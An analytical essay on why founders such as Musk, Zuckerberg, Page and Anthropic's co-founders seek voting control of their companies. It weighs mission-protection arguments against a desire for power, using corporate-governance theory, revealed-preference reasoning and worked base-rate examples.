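Musk's "robot army" remarks are the clearest case of a founder connecting votes with something larger than a business. Electrek points out that he spoke of the army as something "I" would build, and objects that anyone who commands an army has to be removable. The remarks show he understood that influence over Tesla might one day include influence over such an army. But someone who dreaded what a successor might do with the robots would make the same connection. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Musk also said his control should be enough to ensure that Tesla "goes in a good direction". That is more than a wish to keep his job, but he could have meant carrying out a plan as easily as having power.

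The argument needs separate evidence of this kind for each founder, because Musk's words aren't evidence of why Zuckerberg refused a sunset clause or why Anthropic's founders wanted their special share.

Founders' sacrifices for control are hard to measure. In theory, founders pay for control because investors offer less for shares with fewer votes. SpaceX still raised about $75 billion, and its shares rose nearly 20 percent on the first day. Reuters' *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) quotes Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an investment firm, who says most investors no longer think voting rights are valuable. If he is right, Musk paid very little for control. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with equal votes, so we can learn almost nothing from the offering about how much he would have paid.

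The 2017 OpenAI negotiation is harder to explain without a wish for power. Musk was already very rich and had no chief executive's job at OpenAI to protect, yet he ended the talks after Sutskever objected to how much control he wanted. He can't have known how valuable OpenAI would become, but he had described AI as a danger to humanity, and ending the talks meant giving up most of his say over one of the few laboratories trying to build it. Wanting power could explain that choice, but so could a belief that the others would fail without him in charge.

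## The case that control protects a plan or a mission

A founder who believes a project will fail without them has a reason to demand voting control even if they don't enjoy power. Technology founders made this argument long before they were building AI models or robots.

### Google's letter and Yahoo's offer

Google went public in 2004 with ten-vote shares for its insiders. In that year's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page explained that he and Sergey Brin wanted these shares because outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He wrote that the extra votes would make it harder for outsiders to take over or influence Google. He acknowledged that new investors would share fully in Google's economic future but have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions".

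Page also said he wanted to be free to make bets such as funding a project with a 10 percent chance of earning $1 billion. Suppose Google backed ten unrelated projects of this kind at $50 million each. On average they would earn $1 billion for the $500 million spent, but there is a 35 percent chance that all ten would fail. Shareholders might well then replace the founders, even though funding the projects had been a sound decision.

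Page's other reason was that a well-functioning society should have free and unbiased access to information. He wrote that Google therefore had "a responsibility to the world", and that the dual-class structure helped ensure it would meet this responsibility. He compared Google to newspaper companies, such as the New York Times Company, that had used special voting rights to protect serious news coverage. He expected that serving the public would also make shareholders richer in the long run.

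Page admitted that a long-term focus might "simply be the wrong business strategy". His long term was also fairly short, since Google usually expected projects to show some benefit within a year or two and planned around scenarios of three to five years. Those timescales could justify protecting the founders for five or ten years, but Page and Brin still have their special votes 22 years later.

Mark Zuckerberg believes that voting control saved his job after he refused to sell Facebook in 2006. Yahoo had offered about $1 billion for the company, which was then mainly a service for students. *Read the full transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's leaked internal Facebook meetings* (Newton, 2019) records the account he gave employees 13 years later. Facebook had 10 million users, its rival Myspace had 100 million, and an expansion into high schools had disappointed. Zuckerberg wanted to open the site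 to everyone and launch the News Feed, but many of his investors and colleagues doubted that either would work. His refusal left the board "super upset". Fox Business' *How Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg learned his toughest lesson as CEO* quotes him as saying that "nearly everyone else wanted to sell" and that the entire management team left within a year. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is now worth more than a thousand times what Yahoo offered.

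Zuckerberg's experience is a very strong argument for founder control. Almost everyone around him disagreed with him, and he couldn't prove them wrong at the time, but he turned out to be right by a wide margin.

But he may have been less certain at the time than he later made it sound. In Stanford eCorner's *Facebook Refused to Sell* (2010), an interviewer credits Dan Rosensweig, Yahoo's chief operating officer in 2006, with getting Zuckerberg to sign a letter agreeing to sell for $1 billion, though Zuckerberg didn't go through with it. If he did sign, his control let him change his mind, which is useful but different from holding to a plan when everyone else has lost faith.

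Zuckerberg also told the story in April 2016, when he asked shareholders to support issuing non-voting shares, which would let him give away 99 percent of his stake without losing control. *Mark Zuckerberg Controls Facebook and He Intends to Keep It That Way* (Griffith, 2016) reports that he defended the proposal with three examples: refusing Yahoo, resisting pressure to earn money quickly from mobile users, and buying Instagram for $1 billion when many thought the price absurd. Zuckerberg made the same case in *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016), adding that such decisions "don't always pay off right away".

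Griffith pointed out that this was an easy argument to make after two years of excellent results. Founders who refused a good offer and then went bankrupt don't have earnings calls where they can explain the decision. Zuckerberg's examples are good evidence that control can save a valuable project, but they don't show how often it does.

### Idiosyncratic vision

The law professors Goshen and Hamdani developed this kind of argument into a theory in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). Scholars had mostly explained the desire for control by its private benefits. Goshen and Hamdani argued that a founder might insist on control even if she intended to share every gain with investors in proportion to their stakes.

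Their term "idiosyncratic vision" refers to a founder's genuine belief that a strategy will earn more than the market rate of return if she can carry it out properly. She doesn't need to have invented anything. She could be opening a shoe shop on a street that already has ten because she thinks she can run a better one.

But she can't prove it. If she reveals the details, competitors may copy them, and some of the plan's value may depend on her judgement, which investors can't inspect. When the product is late, they can't tell whether the cause is bad luck, a temporary obstacle, laziness or incompetence. Even people with the same facts may disagree about what will happen next. So it's reasonable for the investors to want the power to fire her or close the business, and for her to want the power to stop them.

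Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down after he insisted on perfecting the design before selling anything. At his second company, the investors replaced him with Henry Leland, renamed the company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and made it one of the great successes of industrial history. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that Cadillac also did well, so a project can survive its founder's dismissal.

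Suppose, for example, that a founder and her investors each own half of a company developing a robot that is two years late. They can sell the company today for $120 million, or they can finish the robot, which for simplicity costs nothing more. The company will then be worth $1 billion if the robot works and nothing if it doesn't.

| | Founder's view | Investors' view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot works | 30% | 8% |
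| Expected value of finishing it | $300 million | $80 million |
| Value of selling now | $120 million | $120 million |
| Effect of finishing on a half share | Gain of $90 million | Loss of $20 million |

If the investors have the votes, they will sell, which the founder believes will cost her $90 million. If she has the votes, she will finish the robot, which the investors believe will cost them $20 million. If they had all foreseen this dispute when they founded the company, they could have made a deal. She would have given up as much as $90 million for control, perhaps by accepting a smaller stake, and the investors would have agreed to anything above $20 million.

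The founder in this example gets nothing that the investors don't also get. She wants control only because she thinks the chance of success is 30 percent and they think it is 8 percent. Finishing the robot is the better choice if the true chance is above 12 percent, but nobody can check that when the decision is made. If the investors are right, her control costs the company $40 million in expected value. The result may not settle the argument either, since both sides think failure is more likely than success.

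Economists were slow to accept explanations of this kind, because standard theory held that rational people with the same information should not disagree. Goshen and Hamdani quote the economist Patrick Bolton, who recalled that he and a colleague first modelled conflicts over control as differences of belief. Other theorists almost unanimously advised them to remove the disagreement, so the two assumed instead that founders received private benefits. Founders can fairly complain that academic accounts of their motives came to emphasise private benefits partly because those were easier to fit into a model.

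The theory gives founders only limited support for dual-class stock. Goshen and Hamdani think a founder should ideally own most of the equity as well as hold most of the votes, because she then bears most of the cost of her own mistakes. They warn that dual-class stock leaves investors highly exposed to bad management and self-dealing, and they want close scrutiny of controllers who try to separate their votes from their equity stake.

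The robot company example shows why the size of the founder's stake matters. Suppose she privately comes to agree with the investors that the chance is only 8 percent. Carrying on would lose her $20 million if she owned half the shares but only $2 million if she owned 5 percent, and she might happily accept the smaller loss to keep her salary and avoid admitting defeat. Musk, who owned about 42 percent of SpaceX before its public offering, was fairly close to the founder Goshen and Hamdani have in mind, leaving aside his votes on shares he hasn't earned. Anthropic's seven founders, who together own about a tenth of their company, are much further from that description.

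### When the plan is to be careful

In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is to benefit humanity through responsible AI. The founders don't claim that their control will necessarily make shareholders richer, and the draft warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

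This goes further than Page or Goshen and Hamdani did. Page thought Google's shareholders would profit from its public responsibilities, and the founder Goshen and Hamdani describe expects her investors to profit if she is right. But Anthropic's shareholders could lose money even if its founders are right about everything.

Voting control might protect a chief executive who wants to delay a product for safety. Suppose an AI company has finished a model, and its tests suggest that criminals could use it to break into hospitals' computers. Waiting six months for better safeguards would cost $1 billion. The hospitals would get most of the benefit and the shareholders would pay for it, so they have a financial reason to replace a chief executive who wants to wait. They will be even less patient if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

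Founders who own 10 percent of the company would lose $100 million from the delay, while the other shareholders would lose $900 million. If the founders had given away four fifths of their shares, as Anthropic's have pledged to do, they would lose only $20 million. A controller with a small stake loses little by being careful, but also loses little by wasting the company's money on any other project he favors. The small stake therefore helps the public only if the founders really care about safety and are good at judging it.

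There is also a stronger case for protecting a careful founder than a merely talented one, because some mistakes can't be undone. Apple lost Steve Jobs in 1985 but later brought him back. If a company dismissed a cautious founder and then released a dangerous model, rehiring the founder wouldn't repair the damage.

Anthropic gave examples of revenue it had passed up. It offered Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity, only through a limited access programme. It also chose not to develop image and video generators, to save its computing power for research and safety. Restricting Mythos Preview supports the argument that control protects a mission well. Staying out of image and video generation is weaker evidence, since any company short of computing power has to forgo some products.

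Anthropic also did both of these things as a private company, before its founders had a guaranteed majority of the votes. The examples are therefore evidence that the founders will give up revenue, but not that they need 50.1 percent of the votes to do it. The founders could reply that their early investors knowingly backed a company that put safety first, and that public investors may be less patient. That is plausible, but Anthropic went public only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell.

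Musk's worry about his "robot army" would be the same kind of argument if he fears what his opponents would do with the robots after removing him. But he spoke mainly of his own removal, so a sympathetic listener has to assume that he also wants to protect the public.

### Whether the votes should expire

Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), argue that founder control may be valuable when a company goes public, but that its value tends to fade. The person best suited to lead a company at 30 may not be the best at 60, when both the founder and the industry have changed. Founders also tend to sell shares over the years, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes.

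Shareholders also cannot rely on founders to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose ending the special votes would add $1 billion to a company's value. A founder with a 5 percent stake would gain $50 million but lose control of the company, and might well refuse. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that special votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder agree to extend them.

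*Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) replies, drawing on Goshen and Hamdani's theory, that the law has no reason to impose a deadline for ending dual-class control, because investors who want one can bargain for it. Sophisticated investors negotiate the terms of public offerings, many companies adopt sunset clauses voluntarily, and fewer than a fifth of offerings use dual-class stock. But index investors, such as the pension funds that objected to SpaceX's terms, can't bargain like this.

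A better reply is that a vote on extension would return the decision to the people who can't see what the founder sees. Halfway through a thirty-year project, the founder would be back where Henry Ford was with his first investors. This objection is serious for anyone trying to settle Mars but weak for Google, because if its projects show some benefit within a year or two, investors have plenty to judge by after fifteen years.

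The same reply doesn't help AI founders much if they think the most dangerous period will come soon. A founder who expects the crucial decisions within ten years gives up little by accepting a ten-year limit, and could ask for more time if the forecast proved wrong. Yet Anthropic's founder share has no time limit, and Musk didn't adopt the seven-year limit that the pension officials proposed.

### A trust or a charter instead of named people

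A company can also protect a mission without giving its founders voting control. It can write the mission into its charter, or let a trust choose the directors.

Goshen and Hamdani explain why a written rule is unlikely to be enough. Nobody can foresee every situation, and sometimes nobody can verify the facts that should trigger the rule. A charter written in 2026 can't list the abilities that should delay the release of a model in 2030. Somebody has to use their judgement, though it needn't be a founder.

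Anthropic's founders can make a reasonable case for holding control. They work on the technology every day, while the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are outsiders with other commitments. The founders quit OpenAI in 2020 and have sometimes differed from other AI companies over safety. And OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023 but failed to make the dismissal last. But founders' careers and reputations are tied to the company's success, so a trustee with no stake in it may find it easier to refuse a release.

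Giving power to both the founders and the trust is a sensible precaution, because they could fail in different ways and each can check the other. But the founders would need only a veto to stop the trust's directors from selling Anthropic to a careless buyer, and they have much more power than that. Anthropic could have let them block a sale or a change of mission and let the public shareholders elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

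If founders deserve special votes because of their unusual judgement, the votes should end when they leave. The exchange rules that apply to Unitree require this, but the terms at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX don't. At Anthropic, the September draft counted founders' successors towards the minimum that keeps the founder share in force. Musk can pass his SpaceX votes to relatives, but even if he is the only person who can be trusted with a robot army, that is no reason to trust his heirs with one.

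### "Others would misuse it"

The safety argument, put simply, is that the machines will be dangerous in the wrong hands, somebody will control them, and the founder is safer than anyone else who might. This is a reason to seek power, and it gets stronger the more dangerous the machines are. A founder who sincerely believes it could want as much control as an ambitious one.

This argument is weakest where it relies on founders' belief that they would build AI more safely than anyone else. Musk wanted initial control of OpenAI in 2017, and Sutskever was afraid of what he would do with it. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own laboratory, and Musk eventually started one too. They can't all be the safest people to build AI. If each of them acts on that belief, each bid for control gives the others a new reason to make one.

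Founders could reply that they only have to be safer than whoever would replace them. That is fair, but it depends on who the replacement would be. If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei, directors chosen mainly by the trust would pick his successor, and they have no obvious reason to pick someone reckless. Tesla's board would choose Musk's successor, at least at first. A founder who relies on this reply should be able to say what is wrong with the people who would choose the successor.

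Founders can easily warn about misuse whether or not they mean it, so these warnings don't show who is sincere. Even a sincere founder's intentions may change, as Sutskever warned Musk in 2017.

Goshen and Hamdani's theory of idiosyncratic vision establishes that a founder with no taste for power can have a good reason to insist on voting control, so the demand alone doesn't prove a love of power. The theory doesn't show how many founders are sincere. Goshen and Hamdani say in a footnote that they assume neither founders nor investors value control for its own sake, and they accept that private benefits may motivate some controllers.

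A founder's reason for wanting control does not change what her votes let her do. The founder whose robot is late wants control only to finish it, but once she has control, she can also choose who buys the company, replace any director who annoys her and, if she runs the business herself, decide who gives the robots their orders.

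## How much a demand for votes can prove about motive

Founders who love power and founders who only want to finish building a robot may ask for the same votes. The request is still evidence about what they want, but it is weaker evidence of a desire for power if founders often ask for other reasons.

### What a choice reveals

Economists often judge what people want by what they choose, because people can easily say they want something when they don't. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference, and the idea goes back to a 1938 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained choices by utility, roughly the satisfaction a person gets from something, which nobody could measure. Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*). He would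 define preferences by people's choices, without reference to their mental states.

Samuelson's method requires people to choose consistently. If a shopper takes apples when she could have had pears, she must never take only pears when she could have had apples. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on how economists model choice, sets out the proof that her choices then imply a complete ranking of the options. *Not a behaviorist*, a study of Samuelson's work from 1936 to 1940, argues that from about the middle of 1938 he favoured a theory based on preference rankings and was not trying to abolish utility.

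A founder who asks for more votes shows that he would rather have them than not, but his asking doesn't show why he wants them. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) makes the same point about a riot. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than stay at home. He may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out of it, and not because he wanted a new government.

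The economist Amartya Sen, an early critic of Samuelson's approach, observed in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that it rests on an "assumption of revelation", meaning that people's choices express an underlying preference. The difficulty, as *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains, is that a person may choose strategically, and may even prefer to hide his preferences. Founders have reason to do this when they negotiate. One who would settle for 25 percent of the votes might start by asking for 40.

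In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2011) raises a different objection, that preferences determine choices "only in conjunction with beliefs". *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She had only taken a potion that imitates death, so he could have eloped with her. Anyone who looked only at his choice and the options he really had would conclude that he preferred dying to eloping.

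Suppose two founders each demand a majority of the votes. Ana believes her directors plan to replace her next month, so she thinks she must get the votes or lose her job. Almost anyone who liked the job would demand them too, so we learn very little about her from her demand. That is true even if she is wrong about her directors, because she acted on what she believed. Ben gets on well with his directors, and nobody has ever tried to remove him. We learn more from his demand, because he already has a safe job and is asking for something else.

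Musk is somewhere between Ana and Ben. Tesla's shareholders were not close to ousting him in late 2025, but he said he feared they might, and he had some reason to worry. In 2000 the board of X.com, the payments company that became PayPal, replaced him as chief executive while he was travelling abroad. Someone who has lost a company that way may well overestimate the danger of losing another. But a founder who wanted power for its own sake would also have reason to say he feared dismissal, so it matters whether other evidence supports Musk's claim.

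A founder's demand for votes depends as much on her options as on her beliefs. Super-voting shares usually come as a package that protects her job, her plan for the company and her power over everyone else. A founder who wants only to keep her job may accept the whole package because nobody has offered her a smaller one. We can infer that she prefers the package to ordinary shares, but not which part of it she wanted.

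These objections also make it harder to accuse founders of inconsistency. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's aims or values. In his example, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. She looks inconsistent until we know that she is being polite. Musk can look inconsistent in the same way. He sold voting shares in Tesla in 2022 but wanted votes back in 2024, and he accepted a limit at Tesla that he did not have at SpaceX. A single aim, such as getting as much control as each situation allowed, could explain all of this, and so could a change in his beliefs about robots.

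Founders' own words can help show what they believe and want. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates two ideas that are often held together. The first is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choices, which he rejects, although several philosophers have recently defended it. The second is that economists should consider only choices as evidence. He notes that the usual objection to this second idea is that what people say can also help show what they believe and prefer. Musk's 2017 emails to OpenAI's founders are useful for this reason, even though he was bargaining when he wrote them.

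### How many other founders ask for the same thing

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient has a cough. Nearly everyone with pneumonia coughs, but so do many people with colds, so the cough alone doesn't make pneumonia likely. The doctor also needs to know how common pneumonia is and how often people without it cough. These frequencies are called base rates.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of conduct is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To use it, one starts with the odds that the hypothesis is true, before considering the conduct:

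**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

A probability of 20 percent equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence leaves those odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks.

The best available base rate for founders comes from *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Ritter counted 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, and 15 of them (48 percent) had more than one class of shares. Of all 90 companies that went public that year, 37 (41 percent) did. From 1980 to 2025, the figure was about 10 percent.

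To see how this affects the evidence, imagine 100 founders of technology companies, 20 of whom seek power. These 20 would want control even if their jobs were safe and they had no particular plan to protect. Suppose 90 percent of the power-seekers demand special votes, and so do 48 percent of the others. Suppose also that a rarer term, that founders can't be removed without their consent, appeals to 60 percent of the power-seekers and 5 percent of the others. The 48 percent is borrowed from Ritter, and the other numbers are made up.

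| What founders ask for | Of 20 power-seekers | Of 80 others | Chance that a founder who asks is a power-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special votes | 18 | about 38 | 32% |
| A bar on removal | 12 | 4 | 75% |

A demand for special votes has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 48, or about 1.9, so it raises the probability that a founder is a power-seeker from 20 to about 32 percent. Most founders who ask for special votes aren't power-seekers, although nearly every power-seeker asks for them. A demand for a bar on removal has a likelihood ratio of 12, because so few founders who aren't power-seekers want one, and it raises the probability from 20 to 75 percent.

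The conclusion depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who thinks half of all such founders seek power would go from 50 to 65 percent on learning of the special votes, and to 92 percent on learning of the bar. Someone who starts at 10 percent would reach 17 and 57 percent respectively. Two people who agree about how unusual SpaceX's charter is can therefore still disagree about whether Musk seeks power.

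The 5 percent in the second row matters even more, and it is probably too low. A rare term is informative only if founders with innocent motives don't want it either, and Ana would love a bar on removal. Altman's dismissal in 2023 may have made many founders as nervous as she is. If 12 of the 80 other founders, rather than four, wanted the bar for this reason, the chance that a founder who asked for it was a power-seeker would fall from 75 percent to 50.

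The example also sorts founders into two groups, but real people have mixed motives. A founder might mainly want to reach Mars and also enjoy giving orders. A single probability doesn't measure how much of that founder's demand for votes each motive explains.

### Why Ritter's count is only a rough guide

The example used Ritter's 48 percent as the rate among founders who don't seek power, but his figure covers every company, including any with a power-seeking founder. If 48 of 100 founders demanded special votes and 18 of those were power-seekers, then 30 of the 80 founders who don't seek power also demanded them, or 38 percent. The probability that a founder who demands special votes seeks power would then be 37 percent instead of 32. This correction is small compared with the other problems.

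Ritter counts what companies have when they list, so a founder who asked for special votes and was talked out of it by investors counts as not having them. The count could miss many demands this way. In 2010 only two of 33 technology listings, or 6 percent, had dual-class stock. If a fifth of founders sought power then, and nine tenths of those asked for special votes, at least 18 percent would have asked. So either these invented numbers are far too high for 2010, or most of the founders who asked for special votes didn't get them.

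Some companies in the count do not reflect a founder's wishes. Adams and Ferreira mention Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its parent company, Intel, listed it in 2022 and kept the ten-vote shares and about 99 percent of the votes. In Adams and Ferreira's data for 2000 to 2025, a founder was chief executive at 47 percent of dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 38 percent of single-class companies. More than half of the dual-class companies therefore had a chief executive who was not a founder, although a founder may still have held the votes at some of them.

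A count of companies also doesn't distinguish between kinds of special votes. Ritter classifies a company as dual-class if it has two or more classes of shares, so a founder who accepts a five-year sunset clause and one whom nobody can ever remove would each add one to the total. Ritter's tables don't include how often founders obtain a bar on removal, which is the number that would help most with SpaceX.

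The share also depends on which companies are counted. Adams and Ferreira put it at about 35 percent of all listings in 2025, using stricter filters that exclude, for example, companies with a particular partnership structure. Ritter's 2025 technology group has only 31 companies, so one more or fewer changes the percentage by three points. Pooling his technology figures for 2021 to 2025 gives 84 of 181, or 46 percent, so 2025 was not an unusual year.

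A more serious problem is that SpaceX and Anthropic are much larger than the average company going public. By Adams and Ferreira's calculations, dual-class companies accounted for close to 95 percent of the market value of technology listings in 2025, so special votes are almost standard for companies of this size. If 95 percent of the founders who seek power at such companies demanded them, and so did 90 percent of the others, the demand would raise the probability that a founder seeks power from 20 percent to only 21. Super-voting shares at SpaceX are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of what Musk wants. Useful evidence has to come from terms that other large companies lack.

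### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for two pieces of conduct is valid only if, once the motive is known, neither piece makes the other more or less likely. In the invented example, special votes have a ratio of about 1.9 and the bar on removal a ratio of 12. If that condition held, multiplying the two ratios would give about 22.5 and raise the probability from 20 to 85 percent.

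But suppose that everyone who seeks a bar on removal also seeks special votes. This is likely, because the bar usually works through those votes. At SpaceX, for example, only Class B shareholders can remove Musk, so the clause would protect him far less if he didn't hold most of those shares. The founders who ask for both are then the same 12 power-seekers and four others who ask for the bar, so the probability that one of them is a power-seeker is 75 percent, the same as if we knew only about the bar. Multiplying is valid only if the second piece of evidence would be just as informative to someone who already knew the first.

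Repeated statements can also be mistaken for separate pieces of evidence. Musk asked for more control of Tesla three times between January 2024 and October 2025, but he was repeating one demand, which mostly shows that he meant it. Treating the requests as three separate demands, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 62 percent. The clauses in SpaceX's charter should also count as one piece of evidence, since a founder and his lawyers settle them at the same time for the same reasons.

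Musk's conduct at OpenAI in 2017 adds much more evidence about his motive than another clause in SpaceX's charter would, because he was dealing with different people at a different company, almost nine years before his actions at SpaceX in 2026. The two cases aren't wholly independent, since a lasting fear of dismissal could explain both.

### Founders who never ask

Not asking for special votes is also evidence about a founder's motive, though critics of founder control seldom discuss it. In the invented example, two of the 20 power-seekers don't ask, compared with about 42 of the 80 others. A founder who doesn't ask would have about a 5 percent chance of being a power-seeker.

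That is too generous, because some founders don't ask for special votes they know they can't get. Suppose half of those who want special votes stay silent because their investors would refuse. Then 11 of the 20 power-seekers never ask, and neither do about 61 of the 80 others. The chance that a silent founder seeks power is about 15 percent, not much below the starting estimate of 20 percent.

Founders' bargaining power has grown a great deal. Adams and Ferreira report that about 4 percent of venture-backed companies that went public between 2000 and 2012 had dual-class stock. Among venture-backed technology companies that listed from 2013 to 2025, the figure was nearly 39 percent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) links the rise in dual-class listings to founders' growing power, and reports that the percentage of founder-controlled dual-class companies was twice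 as high in 2006–2019 as in 1994–2005. Founders' characters are unlikely to have changed this much in a few years, so many earlier founders probably would have liked special votes but couldn't get them.

Adams and Ferreira find that most founder-controlled companies in their data listed with a single class of shares. They conclude that any preference founders have for dual-class stock is either not universal or outweighed by something else.

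A founder may also have no need to demand votes. Someone who owns a whole company already controls it. Huang has led Nvidia for decades with a few percent of the shares. The loyalty of OpenAI's staff and investors helped Altman more in 2023 than votes could have, so his lack of special votes is poor evidence that he doesn't care about power.

### Conduct that separates the motives

What a founder does is strong evidence of one motive only if founders with other motives would be unlikely to do the same. Founders face several choices that at least partly distinguish between motives in this way.

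The first is whether a founder seeks votes apart from money. Super-voting shares that come with a large pay award could appeal to someone who only wants money. But nobody would want Anthropic's founder share for its market value, since it has none. A founder who seeks votes like these wants control for some purpose, though that purpose could be to carry out the company's plan. At Tesla, votes and money came together, and nobody can observe how Musk would have chosen between them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* makes a similar point, that what King Charles would do if he could press a button to decide whether the United States stayed in NATO is no easier to observe than what he prefers. Predicting his choice would also require knowing his beliefs, including what he thought each button did.

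What a founder gives up for control is also evidence of his motive. If he gives up money for votes, he wants control more than that money, but he could want it either to carry out a plan or to have power. If he says that a project is vital for humanity, and then abandons it when others insist on sharing control, the project probably wasn't his only reason for wanting control. Musk came close to this when he ended the OpenAI talks in 2017, though if he was sure the laboratory would fail without him in charge, he wouldn't have thought that leaving harmed the project.

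Founders also reveal something about their motives when they refuse a limit that would not have interfered with their stated purpose. Zuckerberg refused a sunset clause tied to events such as his death or departure. The clause would not have threatened his job while he was able to do it and kept most of his shares, so job security can't explain his refusal. He may have wanted to guide Meta after leaving its top job, either because he has plans for it or because he likes having the final say. The clause might also have reduced what his heirs could get for the shares. But a founder whose project will take another thirty years has a good reason to refuse a seven-year limit.

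A founder who cares about a mission should be willing to let an institution protect it, as long as the institution can do the job. Someone who wants power for himself would dislike this, because the institution could overrule him too. But a founder might also insist on personal control for the sake of the mission, if he had watched OpenAI's directors fail to keep Altman out and concluded that institutions are unreliable.

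The right to leave votes to one's children is in one way the weakest sign of a taste for power, though it may look like the clearest. A founder can't use the votes after he dies, and passing them on doesn't help him keep his job while he is alive. The most likely reasons are therefore family loyalty, tax planning or a wish to keep a plan alive. Many charters include routine provisions that let holders move special shares into family trusts. However, the right to pass votes on does undermine the claim that the founder needs them because of his own rare judgement.

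The table applies these tests to four cases. "Unknown" means no reliable public evidence settles the point, and an unknown result counts neither for nor against the founder.

| | Musk | Zuckerberg | Anthropic's founders | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sought votes apart from money? | Not at Tesla; partly at SpaceX, where he can vote shares he hasn't earned | Yes; Meta's plan would let him sell some shares without losing votes | Yes; their joint share has no economic value | Unknown; he received no equity in the 2025 restructuring |
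| Paid a price for control? | Gave up most of his say at OpenAI; the price at SpaceX is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refused limits? | Went without a sunset clause at SpaceX, but accepted that Tesla's shareholders could remove him | Yes, including a clause ending his votes on death or departure | Partly; no time limit, but the share lapses if most of them leave | Unknown; a foundation can replace the board that employs him |
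| Personal or institutional control? | Personal | Personal | Shared by seven people, beside a trust that elects most directors | Institutional on paper, with much personal influence |
| Can pass control on? | Yes, to relatives and certain trusts | Probably; his votes don't end at his death | Unknown; a draft counted successors, but the final terms may differ | No special votes to pass on |

Musk's column contains the most evidence of a desire for power. The strongest evidence is the combination of OpenAI in 2017 and SpaceX in 2026, because the two cases are fairly independent. His acceptance of a limit at Tesla is weak evidence against such a desire. His column is also unusually full because a lawsuit made his private emails public. Much less is known about how Anthropic's founders settled on their share, or about what Altman has asked for in private. Counting the suspicious entries in each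 column would therefore make Musk look worse partly because he has been involved in more litigation.

Zuckerberg's refusal of the sunset clause is narrower evidence but easier to interpret, because the directors listed specific events that would end his control and he rejected all of them. The refusal is strong evidence that he wants more than to keep his job. It is much weaker evidence of whether he wants power for its own sake or to carry out a plan for the company, especially as he believes that control once saved Facebook from a bad sale.

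The motives of Anthropic's founders are harder to judge. Money doesn't explain their share of the votes, and someone who wanted power for himself probably wouldn't choose an arrangement in which three colleagues have to agree with him. But the seven founders could want power as a group, and they took more of it than they needed to keep out careless buyers.

Altman's column in the table is almost empty. It would look the same if he had no interest in power, or if he wanted power a great deal and had found that he could get it without votes. Sutskever's complaint in 2017 suggests that the title of chief executive mattered to Altman, but Sutskever didn't know why.

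Founders could clear up some of this doubt themselves. Musk, for example, could let two thirds of SpaceX's other shareholders dismiss him. That would still protect his plans for Mars from a small group of activists, and he would give up little unless most shareholders lost confidence in him. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 percent of power-seekers would accept such a limit and 60 percent of other founders would. If the probability that a founder seeks power starts at 20 percent, accepting the limit would cut it to 4 percent, while refusing would raise it only to 36 percent. With these numbers, accepting a limit is stronger evidence about a founder's motive than refusing one.

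## Whether people value control for its own sake

Any estimate of how likely a founder is to seek power depends on how common the desire for power is, and the 20 percent used so far was invented. Economists have looked for better evidence by offering people control at a price. If people pay for control that brings no practical advantage, they must value control itself.

### Keeping authority when giving it up would pay

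Economists in Zurich ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013). They paired 504 people, mostly students. Each pair had a principal and an agent, and the principal started with the right to make a decision that affected both. Most participants played ten rounds, changing partners between rounds, and earned points worth money.

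In the version where giving up authority paid best, a round went like this:

1. The principal saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 and the agent 20, another paid the principal 35 and the agent 40, and the rest paid nothing.
2. The principal decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or hand it to the agent for that round.
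3. Each player privately chose how hard to search, from 0 to 100. The number was the percentage chance of seeing what every card paid. Searching cost 25 × (effort ÷ 100)² points, so an even chance cost about 6 points and certainty cost 25.
4. The player without the decision right recommended a card, and the other player chose one.

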